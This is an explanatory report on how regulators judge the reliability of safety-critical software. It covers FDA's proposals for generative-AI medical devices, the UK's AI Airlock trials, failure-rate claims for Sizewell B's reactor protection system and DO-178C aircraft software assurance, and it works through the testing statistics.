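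A device's position on the grid would determine how much evidence FDA wanted. But Covington notes that the agency does not say what evidence each region would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes for devices.

### Testing competence

FDA models its approach to evidence on the way medicine licenses doctors. Examiners test a doctor on a range of skills rather than on every case that might arise, watch the doctor practise, and check again later. The equivalent for a device would be benchmarking, then clinical confirmation, then monitoring in use. The manufacturer would have to test the finished device as patients will encounter it, not just the foundation model (the general-purpose model it runs on).

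Benchmarking means running large numbers of test cases through the device without involving patients. FDA suggests ten elements, and a manufacturer would choose among them according to the device's use and risk. They include recognising emergencies, staying within scope, expressing uncertainty, calculating doses and performing equally well across accents and levels of literacy. The element on robustness, reliability and reproducibility is the one that deals directly with output variability. To assess it, testers would repeat runs, paraphrase questions, change the order of the information and hold long conversations. FDA would penalise errors in both directions, so a program that sent every patient to the emergency department would fail the element on escalation even though it never missed an emergency.

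Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) adds that manufacturers would set the scope, scoring rules, judges and acceptance criteria in advance. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that FDA does not explain how a manufacturer should arrive at the requirements behind those criteria. A usable criterion for variability might require all five runs to recommend the same level of urgency in at least 99% of cases, with a confidence bound above 98%, but FDA does not propose anything this specific.

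Clinical confirmation would follow by one or more of five methods, which expose patients to increasing risk:

- running the device on records of past patients;
- shadow deployment, in which the device works alongside real care but nobody treating the patient sees its output;
- conversations with actors trained to play patients;
- review by clinicians of the device's handling of real cases;
- a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

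FDA might not require a prospective study for every device. Where a question has no single correct answer, a device could be compared with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with the performance of a median clinician. The median is the more lenient standard because, by definition, about half of clinicians meet it.

FDA would allow another language model to grade a device's output if the grader were independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model. Innolitics, which has urged FDA since 2024 to accept such graders, proposed that experts audit the grader against acceptance rates above 95%. When unsafe answers are rare, even an accurate grader can make more mistakes than the device does. If 2% of a device's answers are unsafe and the grader misjudges 5% of both safe and unsafe answers, it will flag 6.8% of all answers as unsafe, and most of those will be safe.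 The human audit therefore has to be large enough to measure the grader's mistakes and correct the result.

### When the supplier changes the model

Fibresolve's manufacturer decided when to update its program, but when a company rents a language model, the supplier may make that decision. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists supplier updates as one of three sources of change, along with the manufacturer's own updates and the continuing evolution of the model. Prompts, document retrieval and guardrails (filters on the model's input or output) can also change.

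FDA's main suggestion is re-benchmarking, in which the manufacturer would test the same capabilities in the changed device and compare the results with those from before authorisation, using thresholds fixed in advance (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Some changes might need only a record in the company's quality system, while others might need FDA's authorisation before release. A predetermined change control plan could cover some foreseeable changes. FDA has not said which changes would fall into each category. It is also asking how manufacturers should detect a supplier's changes, whether through contracts or technical controls.

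In October 2024 Innolitics asked FDA whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough. A nightly test would catch a large change quickly, but one with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year, and a stricter threshold would let smaller declines pass unnoticed for longer. FDA acknowledges that public test questions can also end up in the training data of the next model, whose score then improves without any gain in skill. A company can contract for a fixed version of the model, which delays the problem until the supplier withdraws that version.

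Manufacturers also know little about the models they rent. FDA has therefore suggested a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". The model's developer would give FDA confidential information on the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and its guardrails, along with the developer's commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file, with permission, instead of seeking the information themselves. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each manufacturer would still have to prove its own device safe.

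The commitment to announce updates matters most for variability, because a manufacturer that knows the date of a change can test before and after it. But the file is voluntary, and FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose. A supplier with millions of ordinary customers may see little reason to make the effort for a few device makers.

### What the commenters wanted

RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments on the paper, with widely varying advice. Comments closed on 19 October 2026.

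The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on them. Without these, two manufacturers could describe similar products differently, and FDA reviewers would have no common standard for deciding which description was right. The Chamber also fears that sharp steps between regions of the grid would reward companies for designing around a boundary instead of reducing risk. These criticisms are fair and concern the same gap that Covington found.

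The Chamber disagrees with FDA about patient use, arguing that a tool should not count as riskier merely because a patient uses it. It contrasts a tool that prepares information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. FDA's concern that a patient cannot easily spot a wrong answer applies to both. But in the first case a clinician will see the information before anyone acts on it, so the Chamber is right that how an output leads to action matters more than who uses the tool. The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general ability that no test has shown, and prefers tests of each task the device will perform.

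*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, on the grounds that the makers are best placed to evaluate their tools. Variable output strengthens their case, because a doctor sees one answer for one patient and cannot know how often the same question would have produced another, whereas the manufacturer can ask it a thousand times. IDx-DR's maker already accepts liability by contract, though for a program with a far smaller range of outputs.

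Some lawyers doubt that FDA has authority over devices that do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. In the United States the states license doctors, and a federal "competency" assessment of software comes close to licensing. In an earlier dispute over FDA's powers, the manufacturers' association AdvaMed thought the existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted new pathways, according to Al-Faruque's *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (2025).

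Perhaps the most consequential question in the paper is whether FDA should accept more uncertainty before authorisation in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics argues strongly that it should. A trial tests one version on one group of patients months before launch, and its cost can ruin a small company, whereas monitoring continues through every update and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has an interest in the answer because it sells help with such products, but its point about updates is sound. Lenz observes that FDA has been reluctant to make this trade in the past. The drawback of relying on monitoring is that it finds a fault only after patients have been exposed to it, as happened with Abbott's faulty glucose sensors.

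### Britain's AI Airlock

The UK has begun to collect some evidence on how language models perform in laboratory tests compared with use in clinics. In the AI Airlock, MHRA and developers try out existing device rules on real products. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers the seven products, chosen from 51 applications, that they examined between April 2025 and March 2026.

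One of them was Safe Summarisation, an NHS England tool that drafts the summary a patient takes home from hospital. NHS England wanted to know whether the Federated Data Platform, which links data across the health service, could monitor the tool's performance and support a plan for changing it. Validation combined tests before release with monitoring in use, because controlled tests cannot reproduce the variety of real patients and records. The MHRA left the detailed results to a separate case study, so the programme report's figures for language models come from another product, TORTUS, which listens to consultations and writes the clinical notes.

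TORTUS's developer tested two safeguards, first in a virtual environment and then in shadow deployment. A filter that removes invented content worked well in both. A second guardrail, meant to stop people manipulating the program into exceeding its role, sharply reduced such lapses in the virtual tests but had no significant effect in the clinics, because real clinicians were not trying to manipulate it. Without active guardrails, about 39% of real notes contained material outside the purpose for which the product was intended and tested, compared with 20% with guardrails. The reason for this drop is unclear, since the second guardrail had little effect in the clinics, but the filter for invented content may also have removed much of the out-of-scope material.

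In real use TORTUS had a precision of 0.989, meaning that about 1.1% of what it produced was wrong. Some of MHRA's expert advisers wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100. TORTUS narrowly missed this, although clinicians admitted that they could not guarantee 99% accuracy themselves. The share of notes with an error depends on what precision counts. If it counts single statements, and a note contains 30 of them with independent errors, about 28% of notes have at least one error. Precision does not count omissions. A discharge summary that left out a penicillin allergy could score 100%, so a tool like Safe Summarisation also needs a measure of how much essential information it retains. The advisers' discussion led to a proposal to combine the frequency of errors with their severity.

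Human review is the usual protection against the remaining errors, but it may weaken if staff who have read hundreds of accurate summaries begin to skim. Participants in the Safe Summarisation workshop considered this risk and suggested monitoring how long people spend on each summary and how much they edit it. These signals are imperfect because fewer edits could mean either a better tool or a less attentive reader.

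The case was also meant to help clarify what counts as a significant change, which in the UK can require notification or a new assessment. MHRA gives no numerical threshold. It says that guidance is old and scattered, that manufacturers consult newer European documents that do not apply in Great Britain, and that assessment bodies decide case by case. A supplier's model can also change gradually, which makes significance harder to judge because there is no single event to assess. British law does not yet provide for predetermined change control plans, and MHRA recommends guidance on them.

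The MHRA insists on distinguishing statistically significant changes from clinically important ones. A tool that drafts 100,000 summaries before an update and 100,000 after it could show a statistically significant rise in errors, from 1.1% to 1.3%, even if all the errors were trivial. With 200 summaries each time, a rise from two missed allergies to six would not be statistically significant, though any doctor would want to know about it. Thresholds for change therefore have to be based on harm, and the sample has to be large enough to detect that harm.

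### What a schedule of decreasing review can detect

Developers can also plan to reduce human review. MHRA reports that in another Airlock workshop, the developer of DeepX AI, a tool that triages possible skin cancers, explored whether a predetermined change control plan could let clinicians confirm fewer of its outputs in stages. How many errors such a schedule would detect depends on how many cases clinicians review at each stage. Suppose a program prescribes acne creams from a short list without a doctor's visit. On FDA's axes, it would be highly independent, but its errors should usually have limited consequences. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

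Of the two early stages, approval can stop a bad prescription, while later review may find it after the patient has started the treatment. Both stages produce evidence about the error rate. The amount of evidence is easy to calculate if we assume that each patient receives one prescription, errors are independent and the physician recognises every error.

| True share of prescriptions with a serious error | Chance of at least one in the first 100 | Chance of at least one in the first 500 |
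|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% |

If the first 100 prescriptions contain no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. If the first 500 contain none, that upper bound falls to about 0.6%, or 1.2% if physicians notice only half the errors. A rate of 1.2% may be acceptable for a mild cream but would not be for insulin. The schedule also works as a limit only if someone has decided how many errors would stop review from being loosened further.

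Weekly samples are much less informative, at least until they accumulate. If a program had a 1% error rate and reviewers checked 20 prescriptions a week, they would find an error in about 18% of weeks. If an update then doubled the rate to 2%, they would need roughly 900 prescriptions, or 45 weeks, for an 80% chance of distinguishing the increase from random variation. The 500 earlier reviews would not help, because they cover the program before the update. A company that changed its model could restart the review schedule from the first patient.

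Random samples are least likely to catch errors confined to a few patients. Suppose 2% of patients report an allergy to an ingredient on the list and the program overlooks it one time in ten. Only 0.2% of all prescriptions would be wrong. The first 500 would have a 37% chance of containing no errors, and a random weekly sample of 20 would include one about every 25 weeks. If the physicians drew all 20 from patients with a reported allergy, they would have an 88% chance of finding the fault in a single week.

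## Failure-rate claims for reactor protection software

A reactor protection system gives reviewers few results to check, unlike an acne-prescribing program, which produces one for every patient. The system acts only when the reactor leaves safe conditions, and a single failure could release radioactive material. The operator therefore has to show before start-up how rarely the system will fail, and the regulator limits how low a failure rate the operator may claim. The UK faced this problem in the early 1990s at Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor whose primary protection system depends on software.

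### What the software has to do

A reactor protection system compares plant signals, such as the coolant temperature and the flow of neutrons in the core, with fixed thresholds. Welbourne writes in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power* that when a signal crosses its threshold, the system must drop control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction, then start pumps and operate valves to limit the consequences. About 80 diagrams can represent the logic of such a system, but the Sizewell B program had about 100,000 lines of code.

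*Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* (Betts and Welbourne, 1992) describes a reactor protection system in which four channels monitor the plant and any two can trigger action. This arrangement protects against a broken sensor or processor but not against a programming error, because all four channels run the same software.

Given the same inputs and starting state, the program does the same thing every time, so an input that causes a failure will cause it again until someone corrects the fault. *The Use of Computers in Safety-Critical Applications* (1997), by the UK Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations, explains that engineers describe these failures with a probability because nobody knows which untested inputs trigger a fault, or when the reactor will produce such an input. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the next real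 demand will be one of those inputs.

### One failure in ten million demands

Welbourne derives the target for reactor protection from a limit on radioactive releases. Many national regulators want the combined frequency of all releases to be below about once in a million years. Some faults, such as loss of the water supply that removes heat, can happen up to ten times a year. If *p* is the probability that protection fails when such a fault occurs, 10 × *p* must be below one in a million, so *p* must be below one in ten million (10⁻⁷).

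Sizewell B has two reactor protection systems because nobody could show that one alone was reliable enough. The operator, Nuclear Electric, claimed a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 for the computer-based primary system and 1 in 10,000 for the hard-wired secondary system. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 10 million. The secondary system has the stricter figure because it is simpler, so engineers can examine it more completely.

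Multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the secondary system is no more likely than usual to fail on demands where the primary one fails. If it failed on 1 in 100 of those demands, the combined figure would be 1 in 100,000, a hundred times worse than the claim. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the UK's current nuclear regulator, confirms in *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) that the justification relied on the secondary system being simple and hardware-based. A spokesman quoted in Virus Bulletin's *Sizewell B* (1993) said that an operator could not override it.

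A minister told Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults, but the secondary system only against the "less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989). For the rarest faults, the plant therefore relies on the software alone. This can still meet the target, because if a fault is expected once in 10,000 years and protection has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, a release would occur about once in 10 million years.

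### The evidence and the dispute

According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the regulator at the time, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), would not consent to the software's operation until Nuclear Electric had made an acceptable safety case. In 1991 NII had judged that software could at best support a claimed failure rate of about 1 in 10,000, and only if the operator met a demanding list of special requirements. The claim for Sizewell B was more modest, at about 1 in 1,000.

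The evidence came from development records and from independent analysis of the finished program. Reviewers traced requirements to the code and checked that the machine code in the system matched the source code. They also used static analysis, which examines a program without running it, as Ward (1993) describes in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*. Engineers then ran a representative set of the equipment on a test rig, as Tooley and Stokes (1992) describe in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system*. Welbourne reports 250 person-years of effort, or one for every 400 lines of code.

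The safety case assessors, including the regulator, agreed that this evidence supported a failure-rate claim of 1 in 1,000. Other specialists disagreed. Brian Wichmann, acting chairman of a group on safety-critical software, told The Independent that relying on 100,000 lines of code was unsatisfactory. Roy White of Nuclear Electric replied that the overall safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly. This was a good answer for common faults, which the secondary system also covers, but a weaker one for rare faults. The British Computer Society also sent suggestions in an open letter, but according to Hansard (1993), NII thought the letter raised no safety issue that was not already receiving attention.

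The main technical dispute was about statistical testing, in which engineers choose simulated demands at random, in proportion to how often each kind would occur in the plant. Tests on the rig had produced evidence that the system worked, but critics wanted a test that would measure the failure probability directly, to give more confidence in the figure of 1 in 1,000 rather than to establish a lower one. The Advisory Committee found no objective principle for deciding whether that extra confidence was necessary.

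### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a system fails on a proportion *p* of demands. It passes one random test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with confidence *C* that the true failure probability is below *p*, engineers need enough tests that a system as bad as *p* would pass them all with a probability of no more than 1 − *C*. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − *C* and taking logarithms gives

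*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*).

For 99% confidence and *p* = 0.001, this is −4.605 / −0.0010005, or about 4,603 tests. The last column of the table uses the Advisory Committee's figure of about five minutes per test on the Sizewell B rig.

| Failure probability to rule out | Tests at 50% confidence | Tests at 95% | Tests at 99% | Rig time for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 | 1.6 days |
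| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 16 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 160 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,315 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 4.4 years |

These results match the published figures. The Advisory Committee gives 4,600 and 46,000 tests. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ONR gives 46,000 tests at 99% confidence and about 7,000 at 50%. ONR accepts the 50% figure only for best estimates in a plant's overall risk model. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass all 7,000 tests about half the time, so passing is weak evidence that a system's failure rate is lower than that.

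The formula can also be used to check a claim about the Darlington plant in Canada, which has two computer-based protection systems. Welbourne understood the claimed failure rate for each to be about 1 in 10,000. The testing he describes produced about 10,000 successful trips. If those all came from one system, they support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with only 63% confidence, or about 1 in 2,200 with 99% confidence.

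The critics' test would have needed only 16 days of rig time at Sizewell B, so running time was not a strong reason to omit it. ONR reports that much of the effort in statistical testing goes into specifying the demands and building the rig.

### What the tests assume

The tests have to be independent, so ONR requires the system to start each one in the same state. Repeating a single simulated accident would add almost no information, as with repeated runs on one patient.

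Resetting the system before each test also prevents the tests from finding some faults, such as one that appears only after 30 days of continuous operation. ONR separately expects an extended trial of the full system on site, for example 12 months for the most important reactor systems, and a trial of that length could reveal such a fault.

The mix of simulated demands also has to be realistic. Suppose the software always fails on one kind of accident, which accounts for 1 in 200 real demands but only 1 in 10,000 simulated ones. The system would have a 63% chance of passing all 4,603 tests, even though its true failure probability would be five times the claimed limit. Running more tests with the same unrealistic mix would be an inefficient way to find the fault.

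The testers also have to judge every result correctly, so they need to know in advance what the system should do in each simulated accident and how quickly. If their check missed half of all failures, they would need about 9,200 tests instead of 4,600.

The University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy* describes running the software on simulated hardware so that many tests can run at once. A hundred simulated copies could finish 46,000 five-minute tests in less than two days. Engineers would still have to show that the simulated hardware behaves like the real equipment and that the demands are realistic.

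### One failure or one update

A system can fail this kind of test even if its true failure probability is lower than claimed. If that probability is 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, the system has only a 10% chance of completing 4,603 tests without a failure. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is still only 63%. A manufacturer that wants to pass reliably therefore needs a system with a failure probability far below the limit.

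The formula can allow for a failure if the testers decide this beforehand. With one failure permitted, they would need about 6,600 tests to support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence. But ONR requires the manufacturer to correct any failure and retest the revised version. Statistically, the revised version is a different program, so the earlier successes don't count towards its total. The testers also need to draw new tests, because the developers now know which one the old version failed.

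An update has the same effect even if nothing has failed. Changing one character in a program can alter its response to every demand, whereas in most engineering a small change has a small effect. According to the Advisory Committee, nobody could approve changes to the Darlington software after commissioning because showing that they had not harmed reliability was judged infeasible. The predetermined plans for medical devices avoid this difficulty by testing for a much larger loss of performance. Fibresolve's plan allowed a loss of ten percentage points, which a study of 300 patients could check.

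After a software change, ONR asks for an analysis of how the change affects the safety functions, with rigour in proportion to its impact, and for tests on equipment identical to the installed system. It does not insist on a full statistical test after every change. This is practical, but confidence in the changed software then depends partly on the engineers' argument that the rest of the program still behaves as before.

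### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems across many industries, sorts targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The table gives the ranges for systems that act on demand. Systems that operate continuously, such as those that control a reactor's power, have targets for failures over time instead. ONR classifies nuclear systems by their importance to safety, with class 1 the most important.

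| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free tests to rule out the upper limit at 99% | ONR's usual starting point for |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 44 | Class 3 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 459 | Class 2 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | None |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 | Class 1 |

ONR's limits are stricter than the standard's. ONR expects a class 1 system to be developed using SIL 4 methods, but it accepts no claim better than 1 failure in 10,000 demands for any single computer-based system. If an operator offers no robust justification, ONR limits the claim to about 3 failures in 10 demands.

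These levels set targets for dangerous failures, not for agreement between outputs. Two channels that call for a shutdown a tenth of a second apart both succeed if each acts in time, while four channels that all miss a needed shutdown have failed dangerously even though their outputs match. The levels also do not cover false alarms, so operators need a separate limit on unnecessary shutdowns.

The standard assigns development and checking methods to each safety integrity level (SIL), but a SIL is not a measured failure rate. The Advisory Committee warned that nobody can reliably predict how relaxing those methods will affect a program's reliability. ONR therefore wants the case for software to rest mainly on analysis and good practice, with statistical tests as support. For ready-made commercial devices, EDF Energy (2024) lists statistical tests among the activities that can compensate for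 gaps in the evidence about development.

### Why testing cannot show extremely low rates

Testing becomes impractical only a little beyond the Sizewell B claim. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that a requirement for some critical systems to fail less than once in a billion hours, a familiar target for aircraft systems, was the immediate prompt for their 1993 paper. To show with confidence *C* that a constant failure rate is below λ, a system must run without failure for −ln(1 − *C*)/λ. At 99% confidence, that is 4.6 billion hours for this target, or about 525,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would need 525 years, during which nobody could change the software.

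Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered two ways to avoid excessive testing. One is to use reliability growth models, which forecast the failure rate from the lengthening gaps between failures as developers find and fix faults. But if the last gap was 1,000 hours, forecasting a gap of a billion hours means extrapolating a millionfold, and the last fix may itself have introduced a fault. Butler and Finelli showed that these models still require excessive testing.

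The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of the program. If three versions each failed once in 1,000 demands and their failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a billion demands. However, different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and confirming that joint failures are that rare would take as much testing as confirming the original claim. The Advisory Committee suggested assuming that a second, different program improves reliability by little more than a factor of ten.

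Darlington's two computer systems, at 1 failure in 10,000 demands each, would together fail once in 100 million demands if they were independent, but about once in 100,000 under the committee's rule. ONR still regards the independence of two complex computer systems as an open question. When an operator needs better than 1 in 10,000, ONR normally expects a simple hardware backup, though it can accept two computer systems after a case-by-case review. The design for Hinkley Point C, now under construction, follows the Sizewell B pattern. When assessing its reactor type, ONR required a revised safety case to cover a non-computerised backup and its diversity from the computer-based systems.

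Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), considered a wider range of evidence, including models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. They concluded that combining several kinds of evidence could justify a somewhat stronger claim, but not one of ultra-high dependability. Past success is also weaker evidence of future reliability than people often expect. If an assessor starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, a system that has run for 10,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running another 10,000 without failing.

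Their argument is about what engineers can demonstrate, not what they can build. The Advisory Committee noted that software in hundreds of aircraft had run for years without failing, but that record existed only after regulators had approved the aircraft to fly.

### Adding prior evidence

Bayesian reasoning, which updates an initial belief as evidence arrives, offers a partial reply. The formula for *n* uses only the test results, whereas an assessor who has also read the code and checked its proofs has other reasons for confidence. Suppose that, before testing, the assessor gives a probability θ that the program has no dangerous faults at all. If it does have faults, let its failure probability be *p*. After *n* tests without a failure, the expected failure probability is

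(1 − θ)*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

The assessor does not know *p*, so a conservative analysis uses the value that makes this result as bad as possible. A large *p* would probably have caused a failure during testing, and a tiny *p* would do little harm, so the worst value lies in between. The worst-case results after 4,603 successful tests are as follows.

| Belief before testing that the program has no dangerous faults | Worst-case expected failure probability after testing |
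|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 4,200 |
| 50% | 1 in 16,500 |
| 90% | 1 in 117,000 |

These figures are averages, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier test numbers, which are 99% confidence bounds. But the same tests give results that differ by a factor of 28 depending on the initial belief. A 90% belief would be hard to defend for 100,000 lines of code. The Advisory Committee advised assuming that even programs of modest size contain design faults. The method is more convincing for a small program that mathematicians can analyse completely.

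*Computer Based Safety Systems* cites a related approach that Littlewood and Povyakalo published in 2013 for two software systems. It starts from how confident the assessor is that the two systems are no more likely to fail together than if they were independent. Assessors can then include their doubts about independence in the calculation.

*Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a method based on the system's design. A complex channel does the full job, and a second channel is so simple that it may have no faults at all. If the complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the simple one contains any fault, the two together fail at most about once in 100,000 demands. Multiplying the two probabilities is easier to justify here because whether the simple channel contains a fault doesn't depend on which demand arrives. Assessors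 still have to estimate the 1%, and a mistake in the requirements could affect both channels.

A research report for ONR found that other high-risk industries typically use no more advanced methods than the nuclear industry, and that only the space industry takes a comparably advanced probabilistic approach. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that standards are unlikely to require such quantification because it is not practical for every system. Companies that only follow a standard may therefore miss a chance to reduce risk in systems where quantification is practical.

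### AI in nuclear safety systems

In 1997 the Advisory Committee recommended against using neural networks in high-integrity systems, because their behaviour could be unpredictable and hard to validate. In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the United States jointly published principles for AI in nuclear applications, but these set no limit on the failure probability an operator may claim for an AI system. ONR's general limits for computer-based systems predate the principles and are due for review in December 2026. If ONR applied these limits to a neural network, the operator could not claim a failure probability lower than about 3 in 10 without a robust justification.

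Much of the Sizewell B evidence would be hard to reproduce for a neural network. Static analysis can show that the code performs its arithmetic correctly, but the network's decisions depend on millions of learned numbers that no engineer wrote from a requirement. Statistical testing would be easier to apply, because the formula for *n* does not require a deterministic program. If the software samples its outputs at random, *p* becomes the average failure probability over both demands and runs. But retraining would change the learned numbers, and the count of failure-free tests would restart from zero.

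## Aircraft software and machine learning in flight

British regulators do not accept claims that a reactor's protection software will fail less than once in 10,000 demands. The target for airliners is far stricter: a failure that would destroy the aircraft may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No practical amount of testing could show that a program meets that figure, so aviation regulators do not require manufacturers to show it. They require more careful development and checking for programs whose failure would be more severe. This approach works for programs that engineers write from requirements, and regulators are now trying to adapt it to machine learning.

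### Severity and permitted probability

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024) describes one way to comply with the safety rule for systems on transport aircraft. The manufacturer lists the ways each system could fail and judges how each failure would affect the aircraft and the people on board. Failures with worse effects must be rarer.

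| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the pilots | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the pilots, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) |

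A complex program may have only a few kinds of failure to classify. The FAA's example is a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. The system can fail only by raising a false alarm, giving misleading information or ceasing to predict.

The permitted probabilities are averages over the life of a fleet. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours, a catastrophic failure with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a 6% chance of ever happening. The FAA describes such a failure as one that nobody expects in the life of the fleet. Because data on component failures are imprecise, the FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times higher, which would raise the chance to about 16%.

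British authorities arrived at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure while certifying Concorde. They wanted all catastrophic system failures together to occur no more than once in 10 million flight hours. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the total. The FAA adopted the figure in 1982. An aircraft with 300 possible catastrophic failures could meet the limit for each one and still have three times the total risk originally allowed.

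The FAA does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. Designers therefore add backups, and the probability limit applies to the combination of failures. Suppose a component fails once in a million flight hours, which is catastrophic only if its backup has already failed unnoticed. If the backup is in that failed state one-thousandth of the time, the combined probability is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA generally wants the chance of an unnoticed failure to be no more than 1 in 1,000, so a backup that fails once in a million hours needs a check at least every 1,000 hours.

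### Software levels under DO-178C

This arithmetic suits parts that break at random, but software fails because of mistakes in its requirements, design or code. The FAA accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex system, so it relies on development assurance, the planned work of finding and correcting these mistakes. It expects more rigorous work where a failure would do more harm.

The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the industry body RTCA published in 2011. It assigns each program a level based on the worst failure the program could contribute to.

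| Level | Worst failure | Objectives to meet | Objectives needing an independent check | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition, shown to affect its decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision, with each outcome |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No code coverage required |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

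An objective might be that each requirement is accurate, or that the code does what the requirements specify. Reviewers trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. Any limit on output variability is therefore in the program's own requirements, which might require a displayed altitude to be within 20 feet of the true one.

To illustrate the last column, suppose a program controls the panels that slow an aircraft after landing. It raises them if there is weight on the wheels and either the wheels are spinning or the aircraft is below 10 feet. A single test that raises the panels may execute every statement, which is enough for level C. Level B needs a second test in which the panels stay down, and level A needs at least four tests in total.

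| Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Below 10 feet | Panels rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two tests differ only in the weight on the wheels, so they show that this condition affects the result. The first and third tests do the same for wheel spin, and the last two do the same for height. With ten conditions, testers need as few as 11 tests, instead of the 1,024 needed to cover every combination.

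Testers write these tests from the requirements, not from the code. If the tests never run some of the code, either a test or a requirement is missing or the code has no purpose. Coverage measures how thoroughly the tests have exercised the program, not how often the program is wrong. When the manufacturer changes the program, it has to work out which requirements, code and tests the change affects and repeat the work on those.

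### Whether the process supports the number

Level A applies to programs whose failure could be catastrophic. DO-178C's levels do not imply failure rates, so the standard warns against treating level A software as if it failed less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini's conclusion about ultra-high dependability also applies here.

Some evidence also suggests that software built to the stricter levels does not contain fewer mistakes. In 2003 the British engineer Andy German reported on static analysis of military aircraft software that had already been through development and testing. The analysts found no discernible difference in the rate of anomalies between level A and level B programs, though only about 1% of the anomalies affected safety. This is limited evidence against the standard, because the two levels differ by only two objectives, some independent checks and the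 stricter coverage rule, and a count of anomalies does not show how often a program would fail in flight.

Defenders of the process can point to its record, and FAA has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft safety in service remains acceptable. One accident illustrates how much such a record can prove. In October 2008 the flight-control computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 reacted to false spikes in sensor data and pitched the aircraft down twice, injuring more than 100 people. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced this to a flaw in how the computers filtered the data, and knew of no other such event in 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. One event in 28 million hours is within the limit for a hazardous failure, but the 95% upper confidence bound, about one in 6 million, is slightly above it. Supporting a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour with the same confidence would take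 about 3 billion flight hours without a failure.

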